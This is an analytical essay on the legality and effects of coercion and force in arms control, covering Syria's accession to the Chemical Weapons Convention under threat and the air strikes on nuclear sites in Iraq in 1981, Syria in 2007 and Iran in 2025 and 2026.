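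### Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Syria is the clearest case of a state that joined a treaty under a threat of force. It belonged to the NPT but had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than 800 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, according to GPIL's *Germany works to strengthen the international response*. Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but that treaty bans the use of chemical weapons only in wars between states, and Syria was fighting a civil war.

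The United States prepared to strike Syria without the Council's authorisation, which Russia would have vetoed. On 9 September a reporter asked John Kerry, the American secretary of state, whether President Bashar al-Assad could do anything to prevent an attack. Kerry replied that he could give up his chemical weapons, and within an hour and a half Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, phoned him to take up the idea. On 14 September the two ministers announced a plan to remove the weapons by mid-2014, and Syria acceded to the Convention the same day (Hayashi 2018, *Benefits of a Legally Non-Binding Agreement*).

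The plan was an unsigned, legally non-binding text in English. It said that Syria must let inspectors go anywhere and should produce a full list of its weapons within a week. Hayashi points out that, under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty between the United States and Russia could not have imposed these duties without Syria's written consent. A non-binding text could state them and rely on the American threat to make Syria comply.

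On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, adopted the plan as a formal decision. Hours later the Council adopted Resolution 2118, which ordered Syria to comply with the decision. The resolution omitted the usual phrase "acting under Chapter VII", but it found a threat to the peace and cited Article 25, and lawyers generally accept it as binding. The Convention formally entered into force for Syria only on 14 October, so the Council's order bound Syria first.

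Russia and the United States did not settle whether the Council was committed to imposing measures if Syria did not comply. Their text said that it "should". When Kerry described this as a commitment, Lavrov interrupted him to repeat the word "should".

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of them away by June 2014. But it had not declared everything, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2020 OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the government was responsible for several attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The inspectorate had never before formally accused a party of breaking the ban on use. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over earlier attacks. In 2021 the Convention's other parties suspended Syria's voting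 rights.

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities began to co-operate with inspectors. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW disclosed the find in its monthly update of 26 May, and Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) noted that other stocks could fall into the wrong hands. Syria recovered its voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September its authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The OPCW's director-general praised Syria's co-operation on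 24 November, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

The threat of force removed a large arsenal within a year, after persuasion had failed. But Assad's government remained dishonest, and once the strikes were called off, Russia could block the penalties that the Council had promised. Joining the treaty still had some value, because it gave inspectors a legal right to investigate and let others accuse Syria of violating it.

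### Whether consent given under threat counts

Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) may fall under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which voids a treaty procured by an unlawful threat or use of force. A week before Syria acceded, two American senators were drafting a resolution that would have given it 45 days to sign the CWC or face "all elements of national power". The American law professor Jack Goldsmith warned in *Manchin/Heitcamp Syria Proposal and the Vienna Convention on Treaties* (2013) that Syria would have "a good argument" that a ratification made under that threat was void.

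Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only armed force. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen, 2025) explains that the conference that finished the convention rejected proposals from the Soviet bloc and developing countries to include economic and political pressure. A state that joined the Montreal Protocol to escape its trade bans therefore could not use Article 52 to avoid its obligations.

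The American threat of military force against Syria was probably unlawful, because the United States had no authorisation from the Council and was not defending itself against an attack. *What the Standoff Over Chemical Weapons in Syria Says About Article 2(4)* (Klingler, 2013) points out that the Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, but adds that states often get away with threats.

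The threat must also have brought about the state's consent to the treaty. Rasmussen argues that this link must be direct, and that it is not enough for the treaty to have been impossible without the threat. Assad told Russian television that he was giving up his weapons at Russia's request and that American threats had not influenced him. He had good reason to say so, but his government had stayed out of the Convention for two decades and joined within days of the threatened strikes.

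On these facts Article 52 seems to apply. It makes no exception for a good treaty or for a government that has gassed its own people. It also makes a coerced treaty void from the start, so the coerced state cannot make it valid merely by tolerating it.

Rasmussen argues that the Council can approve a coerced treaty afterwards, although other lawyers dispute this, and Resolution 2118 might count as approval. He also thinks that states should normally wait for an authoritative ruling before treating a treaty as void, and nobody sought one over Syria. Even a successful challenge would have gained Assad little, because the Council had itself forbidden Syria to possess chemical weapons in Resolution 2118, and under Article 43 an invalid treaty does not release a state from duties it has independently of that treaty.

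Syria's change of government may have removed the remaining doubt. When the International Law Commission drafted the rule, it concluded that a state that wished to keep the treaty once it was free of the threat would in effect be making a new treaty on equal terms. Syria's new authorities have taken up their vote in the OPCW and are destroying the weapons that Assad hid, and no one is threatening to bomb them if they refuse.

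## The air strikes on reactors in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and their legal defence

Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and 2026, when American forces also attacked. Supporters of tougher enforcement sometimes cite these raids as examples, although all three countries were parties to the NPT.

### When a state may strike first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force. Apart from action authorised by the Security Council, the only exception is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must use only necessary and proportionate force and must report to the Council. It also has the burden of justifying its action, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026).

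The Council authorised none of the raids, so their legality depends on whether a state may defend itself before anyone has attacked it. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, described three views in Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026). The strict view, which many governments in the global South hold, allows force only after an armed attack. The anticipatory view also allows it against an imminent attack. The preventive view allows it against a danger that could arise later. Nearly all states and lawyers reject the preventive view, because a government could use it to attack any rival it feared. George W. Bush's administration adopted a preventive doctrine in 2002 and relied on it, among other arguments, when it invaded Iraq the next year.

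The anticipatory view is older than the Charter. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Supporters of the anticipatory view argue that the Charter kept this older right because it describes self-defence as "inherent". Opponents reply that the Charter's phrase about an armed attack would then have little purpose. According to ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University, neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice has ever clearly endorsed striking first.

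Those who accept the anticipatory view disagree about what "imminent" means. In the narrow sense, an attack is imminent when it is about to happen, as when an army is massing on the border. In a broader sense, it may be some way off, provided that the attacker intends to make it, has the means, and will soon be impossible to stop. Lawyers call this the "last window of opportunity".

Governments that fear a rival's nuclear programme usually rely on the last-window argument, because a finished bomb is easy to hide and could destroy a city. The argument depends heavily on proof of intent. Without that proof, it differs little from the preventive view, since every unfinished reactor gives an enemy a last chance to bomb it before it starts operating.

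### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s and six F-15s attacked the Osirak reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad (Ruys 2018, *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*). They flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace to reach it. France had designed the reactor, which was still under construction, and French technicians were supervising the work. The raid reportedly killed one of them (Shoham, *The Israeli Aerial Raid Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*).

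Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said the next day that Iraq had meant to make nuclear bombs there for use against Israel. His government cited "sources of unquestioned reliability", according to the Country Studies handbook on Iraq. Iraq maintained that the reactor was for research and, eventually, electricity. Time's *Attack* reported that Israel, a small country, feared a single strike could destroy all its airbases and leave it unable to retaliate. In an early form of the last-window argument, Begin's government added that the reactor would soon be running, and that bombing it then would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

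On 12 June Israel's ambassador told the Security Council that his country had exercised its "inherent and natural right of self-defense" under Article 51, according to the UN Security Council's record of the debate. This was difficult to argue because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression treats the first use of force in breach of the Charter as prima facie evidence of aggression, as Mallison and Mallison point out in *The Israeli Aerial Attack of June 7, 1981*. Israel also could not show that Iraq was about to attack, since the reactor had never run and so had made no plutonium.

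The UN Security Council rejected the defence on 19 June by fifteen votes to none, with the United States in favour. *Resolution 487 (1981)* strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. It recalled that Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had testified that these had worked satisfactorily so far. It also noted that Israel had not joined the treaty.

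The members went on to call the raid "a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime". Under the NPT, a state that gives up nuclear weapons and admits inspectors may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. As far as the inspectors could tell, Iraq had done what the treaty required, and Israel, which refused inspection of its own main reactor, had bombed Iraq's anyway. Israel answered that inspectors could check what Iraq had done with its nuclear material but not what it meant to do later. Safeguards do have this limit, but it applies to every party with a civilian nuclear programme, so the argument could justify raids on a great many countries.

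The Council held that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction, but it neither ordered Israel to pay nor imposed sanctions. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, said her government considered the raid unlawful only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The United States also delayed a delivery of F-16s to Israel until that August. The condemnation was unanimous, but the United States, the state with the most influence over Israel, had left open the possibility that a similar raid might be lawful if diplomacy had failed.

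The raid's best-known scholarly defender, the American law professor Anthony D'Amato (2010), argued in *Israel's Air Strike upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, first published in 1983, that nuclear weapons are so destructive that they call into question all the inherited rules on using force across borders. He thought many of the reasons for those rules no longer held, but that the values behind them mattered more than ever because "the stake is global survival". He presented these points as questions about an incident that other lawyers had treated too simply.

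His argument does not show which state may act. If the danger of nuclear weapons allows a state to bomb a reactor, Iraq could have claimed the same right against Israel's reactor at Dimona, which was already running without international inspection.

Other defenders relied on the wording of Article 2(4), which prohibits force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", because Israel had taken no land and had left Iraq's government in place. But the article also prohibits force inconsistent with the UN's purposes in any other way, and the Council quoted that clause before condemning the raid. The International Court of Justice had also rejected a similar defence in 1949, after Britain swept mines from Albanian waters without permission.

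A third defence was that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, so the raid was an ordinary act in a continuing war. D'Amato rejected this in *Israel's Air Strike Against the Osiraq Reactor* (D'Amato, 2010), arguing that any fighting between the two states would be a separate breach of the peace, on which the Council could act, whatever their governments believed. Israel made much the same claim of a continuing war about Iran more than forty years after the raid.

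### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site known as Al-Kibar or Dair Alzour. Israel made no official comment. According to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Syria complained quietly about the violation of its airspace, and the public learned what the target had been mainly through leaks from American and Israeli officials. The Security Council passed no resolution.

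Few governments wanted to raise the matter of the Syrian reactor. *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions* (Hibbs, 2011) explains that many thought it had lost its urgency once the building was gone. Israel was trying to negotiate with Syria, while the United States and European governments hoped to draw Syria away from its alliance with Iran.

Hibbs also explains that neither Israel nor the United States told the IAEA about the site before the raid because they feared Syria would respond by declaring the reactor. The NPT allows parties to build reactors if they declare them and accept inspections, so a declaration would have made the bombing much harder to justify. Syria was violating its safeguards agreement by keeping the site secret, but Israel wanted to eliminate the reactor rather than restore Syria's compliance, and the treaty's procedure might have left the reactor standing.

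In April 2008 American officials showed Congress photographs taken at the Syrian site before the raid. They were highly confident that the building was a reactor and that Syria had worked with North Korea on nuclear matters. They were less sure that Syria wanted it for weapons, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had buried the remains and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli missiles.

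In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building Israel had bombed in Syria was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (IAEA, 2011) describes the evidence. The building's size and layout resembled those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and its pumps could supply enough river water to cool a reactor of that type. After the bombing, Syria rerouted the pipes to a water-treatment plant, which it claimed was their purpose. The agency regretted that nobody had given it the information in time, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

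On 9 June 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, but only by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. China and Russia voted against, as Crail reported in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Some abstaining governments thought that a "very likely" reactor was too weak a basis for a referral. Russia argued that the site no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace. A diplomat from an abstaining country said similarly that the Israelis had destroyed any threat there had been. The raid that removed the reactor had therefore also weakened the case for holding Syria to account, and the Council took no action.

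Israel acknowledged the raid only on 21 March 2018. Its leaders then described it as part of a policy of preventing Israel's enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons, and did not present it as a defence of the NPT.

Syria's new government has since settled most of the factual dispute. On 17 July 2026 it notified the IAEA of a store of nuclear material left by Assad's government (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*), and inspectors visited the store the following month. The IAEA confirmed in its report of 1 September that the bombed building had been a reactor under construction. It counted about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal that Syria had never declared, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

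Inspectors first saw the 73 tonnes of uranium metal in Syria in August 2026, but AP's *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026), in the version that Arab News published, dates the discovery to inspections in August 2024. Inspectors did take samples in Syria in 2024, and Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* reported that they contained uranium particles.

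The report also supplied some of the evidence that American officials had lacked in 2008. According to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026), it identified a site that Syria had intended for "planned reprocessing activities", which separate plutonium from used fuel. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said a reactor of this type was very efficient at making material for weapons. On 9 September the board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to Murphy's *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). At the same meeting, Iran again condemned Israel's attack on Syria as aggression.

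Israel was right that the Syrian building it bombed was a reactor, and probably right that it was meant for making weapons. That strengthens the moral and political case for the raid more than the legal one. The reactor had not started up, Syria would still have had to extract plutonium and build a weapon, and Israel has never published evidence that Syria planned to use one.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

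Iran's programme was much larger and less secret. By June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons need. By one IAEA measure, this would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear facilities, military bases, senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. These three sites enriched or processed uranium and were not reactors, but Israel had also struck an unfinished reactor at Arak.

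Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, told the Security Council that the operation against Iran was a necessity and not "a war of choice". *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025) reports that Israel and the United States argued that Iran was in the final stages of assembling a nuclear device and that this was the last chance to stop it. Israel kept most of its intelligence secret. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, also invoked the collective self-defence of American troops and Israel. A state may use force to defend an ally only if the ally itself has a right of self-defence, so much of the American case depended on Israel's own claim to self-defence.

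Lawyers disagreed about whether the facts met the last-window test. Some defenders of Israel's operation argued that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict and that waiting for a nuclear attack could be catastrophic. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen treated the imminence of the nuclear threat as important in assessing it.

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American law professor, answered that an armed conflict requires an exchange of organised fighting, and that there was none when Israel attacked on 13 June. A group of UN human rights experts found "no evidence whatsoever" that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack on either country. Grossi, whose inspectors had just reported Iran's violations, said they had no sign of a systematic weapons effort like the one Iran had pursued until the early 2000s. Iran's enriched uranium showed that it was gaining the means to make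 a bomb, but the last-window test also requires an intention to use it.

Some allied governments distinguished the legality of the strikes from their legitimacy. President Emmanuel Macron of France conceded that the American strikes had no legal framework, but saw "a legitimacy in neutralising" Iran's nuclear facilities. Critics replied that a good objective did not make the strikes lawful.

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, striking its missile and nuclear programmes and its political and military leaders. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said he wanted to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and to remove "imminent threats", and he urged Iranians to take over their government. At other times his administration spoke of protecting Iranian protesters. Using force to change a government, or to rescue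 its people without the Council's authorisation, is not a generally accepted exception to Article 2(4).

The United States set out its formal defence in a letter to the Security Council on 10 March. It described Iran's conduct as a long pattern of attacks within an ongoing armed conflict, and said it was acting in defence of Israel as well as itself. D'Alessandra called the claim of a continuing conflict with Iran factually wrong, because the two countries had not been fighting before 28 February.

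Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had offered another reason on 2 March, which he later withdrew. He said that Israel was going to attack whatever the United States did and that Iran would then have retaliated against American forces, so the United States struck first. The Israeli scholar Eliav Lieblich objected that a state cannot claim to pre-empt retaliation for an attack in which it takes part. He argued that it must first withdraw and, if it has influence over its ally, try to dissuade it. American intelligence had helped Israel kill Khamenei.

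The legal case was weaker than in 2025, even in the view of some lawyers who had taken Israel's earlier arguments seriously. Shany and Cohen argued that the threat was less imminent because a ceasefire had ended the fighting in June 2025 and the earlier strikes had, by all accounts, set back Iran's nuclear programme. They found the American justification weaker still, leaving aside any claim that the United States was defending Israel. Milanovic considered the attack unlawful even on the broadest understanding of imminence, and doubted that it was necessary while the United States and Iran were negotiating. Hours before the attack began, Oman's foreign minister, the main mediator, had said that Iran agreed never to hold material for a bomb.

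D'Alessandra reported that most international lawyers did not accept the reasons given for the 2026 war as valid. Those who disagreed mostly proposed changing the law instead of arguing that the attack complied with it. Some scholars suggested that governments' muted criticism might show that they accepted certain wars as "illegal but legitimate", or that a right of self-preservation against existential threats was emerging.

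Governments' actions are better evidence of their legal views than their silence, which may only show that they did not want to offend the United States. If an attack is aggression, other states must not assist it. Many American allies refused to let the United States launch attacks from bases on their territory, and Britain at first refused the use of Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean. Twenty-two countries later offered help, but only to defend Gulf states against Iranian retaliation or to escort tankers once the fighting was over. The refusals strained relations with a powerful ally, so the legal doubts behind them were probably sincere.

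### What kind of precedent the strikes set

| Strike | State attacked | Attacker | What the IAEA had established at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | NPT party | Israel, a non-party | Safeguards had worked satisfactorily |
| Syria, 2007 | NPT party | Israel, a non-party | Nothing, as nobody had told it of the reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | NPT party | Israel, a non-party, and the United States, a party | Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement |
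| Iran, 2026 | NPT party | Israel, a non-party, and the United States, a party | Inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in 2025 |

Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the NPT, so none of these strikes enforced a treaty against a state that had stayed out of it. The strikes also did not legally enforce the NPT against its parties, because Israel could not invoke breaches of a treaty it had never joined, and the NPT gives nobody a right to bomb a violator. When a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board reports it to the Security Council, which decides what to do. Israel bombed Iraq when inspectors had found no breach, and Syria before they had heard of one. It attacked Iran a day after the board found a breach, before the Council could respond.

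The attackers' main legal argument, self-defence, does not depend on treaty membership. If fear of a future nuclear attack were enough to justify force, it would do so against any state, whether that state had joined the treaty, left it or, like Israel, never joined. If such fear is not enough, the target's absence from the treaty does not make it enough. A government that wants to bomb a hold-out's facilities would therefore have to show that an attack was imminent, just as it would against a party. Bombing a hold-out is, if anything, harder to justify, because the hold-out has broken no promise by building what the treaty forbids.

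The raids also do little to establish a new customary right of preventive force, because states have not accepted them as lawful. In 1981 every member of the Security Council voted to condemn the attack on Iraq. Most governments said nothing about the 2007 raid on Syria, but Israel had not admitted it or offered a legal reason for it, so there was no legal claim for them to accept. In 2025 some governments approved of the result of the strikes on Iran without calling the strikes lawful.

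Still, the official response to such strikes was milder in 2025 than in 1981, which may encourage other states to carry out their own. The ANU Reporter article gives the example of Japan, where some people have discussed acquiring nuclear weapons to deter China. If Japan moved towards acquiring them, China or North Korea could repeat the arguments that Israel and the United States have made about Iran.

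## What the strikes did to the nuclear programmes

The raid on Syria probably ended a nuclear programme, while the raid on Iraq slowed one route to a bomb but drove the work into hiding. These judgements rest on how close each country would have come to a bomb if nobody had attacked it. The fact that neither ever built one is weak evidence that the strikes worked, because either might have failed anyway. Nobody can yet judge the strikes on Iran, because inspectors have not been able to see what survived.

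### Iraq

Iraq wanted its French reactor at least partly for weapons. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic bomb. According to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq had first asked for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France sold it a research reactor much less suited to the purpose.

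Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a running reactor. To collect a useful amount, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in and around the core, remove it and separate the plutonium chemically. Estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made differed by a factor of eight.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
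| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Five kilograms is enough only for the most sophisticated kind of bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build. The times also apply only if Iraq evaded every inspection. The US Congressional Research Service thought that even then Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead.

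Reiter argued that Iraq could not have hidden plutonium production at the reactor. French technicians were always at the site and filed daily reports, IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have watched the reactor pool. Making plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms. It would also have used much more fuel than research did, and France, the supplier, could have stopped sending it.

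Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among the critics who thought the inspections would fail. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the site. Reiter replied that some French technicians had stayed throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's argument is weaker for the years after 1989, because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until then. But Iraq would still have needed French fuel, so using the reactor to make a bomb would have been slow and conspicuous.

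The raid gave Saddam a stronger motive to seek nuclear weapons. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and later put him in charge of the programme. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are best treated as rough, because Reiter drew much of his history from Iraqi scientists who dispute one another's accounts.

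Iraq also made the programme secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to remain in the NPT, telling him, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could keep confirming that the reactor was destroyed while Iraq worked at undeclared sites. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings.

Using several new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had nuclear ambitions but no organised weapons programme before Israel's raid. The study concluded that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also forced it to take a harder and slower technical route. Despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons a decade later. Reiter thought the weapons effort had started before the raid, citing a memoir by a former Iraqi scientist who wrote that Saddam ordered a bomb in December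 1979.

Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, argued instead that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991, and that sanctions and inspections then prevented him from ever building one. Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and that it never overcame the problems of supply and engineering.

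Reiter answered that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 in either case. Its scientists had not yet solved several problems of weapon design, such as making the explosive lenses that compress the core, and they would have faced the same problems with plutonium. They were also making progress in enriching uranium. By August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, they had one working enrichment centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

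On this evidence, the raid may have delayed Iraq's nuclear programme somewhat, but Iraq used that time to build a larger one that inspectors could not see. The 1991 war and the UN inspections after it stopped that programme. Both happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

### Syria

The Syrian reactor was much closer to producing plutonium when Israel bombed it. Murphy's *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Grossi called it "almost completed" but cautioned that nobody could judge the former government's intentions. Amos Yadlin, the former head of Israeli military intelligence, recalled in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) that his agency had expected the reactor to start up within about two months.

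Syria is not known to have tried to rebuild the reactor. The jihadist group Islamic State captured the surrounding area in 2014. Without the raid, Assad might have had plutonium when the civil war began in 2011, or Islamic State might have captured a reactor and its used fuel. President Bush had wanted to expose the reactor and put diplomatic pressure on Syria instead of bombing it, and it is impossible to know whether that would have worked.

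The 2026 findings showed how much the raid had left untouched. Syria had made the reactor's fuel in its own plant and kept it in a separate store (Zappei, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, 2026). Grossi said his inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). When the civil war broke out, the IAEA had no firm information about where the fuel was (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

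Israel chose to hit only the main reactor building. Yadlin explained that any uranium Syria held would lose its value once the reactor was gone. This was largely correct, because natural uranium is useless for a nuclear bomb unless a country can enrich it or turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor. Syria now has no known means of enriching uranium or making it into fuel, according to The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*.

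About 73 tonnes of uranium metal stayed out of inspectors' sight for nineteen years after the 2007 raid in Syria, including a long civil war in which an armed group might have found it. The IAEA has not established when Syria made the fuel rods, so some of that work may have continued after the raid.

The programme also suffered setbacks other than the raid. In August 2008 Israeli commandos killed Mohammed Suleiman, the general who, by Israeli accounts, ran it, and the civil war later left Assad fighting to survive. Assad's successors were also under pressure when they disclosed the uranium in July 2026. NEI Magazine reported that Israel had threatened new air strikes if Syria left the site unsecured.

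### Iran

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Before then, Iran could have enriched its 60 per cent uranium to weapons grade fairly quickly. Without those plants, that should take much longer, unless Iran has another plant.

Iran may have a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025, before the strikes, and inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

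Inspectors have not visited any of the bombed sites since June 2025. They have also been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which they should check every month under the agency's guidelines. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The strikes may have buried it, or Iran may have moved it.

Iran suspended its co-operation with the IAEA under a law passed in late June 2025, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). But that month the agency's board passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A year later, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station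 in the latest quarter.

On 9 September 2026, the day it cleared Syria, the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October (International Business Times, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council*, 2026). China and Russia voted against the referral and can veto any new measures, so the Council is unlikely to act. The Council's earlier sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025.

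Iran's foreign ministry replied that the American and Israeli attacks had caused the alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This is partly true of the bombed sites, although the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out. The attacks do not explain Iran's failure to co-operate with an older investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives that failure as the reason for the referral.

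Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the NPT. In November 2026 a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the state's English-language broadcaster. The government has not called for withdrawal. It told the IAEA the same month that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack, but that it was firmly committed to resuming them when conditions allowed.

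If Iran did leave the treaty, inspectors would lose the legal basis it gives them for demanding access. The strikes would then have helped to push a member out of the treaty, which neither of Israel's earlier raids did.

### The wider record

The American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have studied attacks on nuclear programmes as a group. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and 2007 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. The main cases are these:

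| Target | Attacker and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant, Norway, 1942–44 | British commandos, Allied bombers, saboteurs | First raid failed; bombing cost a few months' production; saboteurs then sank a ferry carrying the heavy water |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1980 | Iranian jets | Minor damage |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli jets | Reactor destroyed |
| Bushehr power station, Iran, from 1984 | Repeated Iraqi air raids | Varying damage to an unfinished plant |
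| Many sites in Iraq, 1991 | American bombing in the Gulf War | Some plants badly damaged, others missed or unknown to the attacker |
| Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq, 1993 | American cruise missiles | One method of enrichment significantly set back |
| Machine-tool plant, Iraq, 1998 | American and British strikes | Apparently the only nuclear-related site attacked in the campaign |
| Reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli jets | Reactor destroyed |

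(Heavy water is used in some types of reactor, and Germany wanted Norway's for its wartime nuclear research.)

The United States considered bombing China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it both times. In the 1980s India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute. China, North Korea and Pakistan all went on to test nuclear weapons, while Iraq and Syria, which were attacked, never did.

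This comparison makes strikes look more effective than they are, because governments are more likely to attack when they expect to succeed and find the likely consequences acceptable. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one main plant, and neither country was about to build a bomb. Those programmes would also have been easier to stop by other means.

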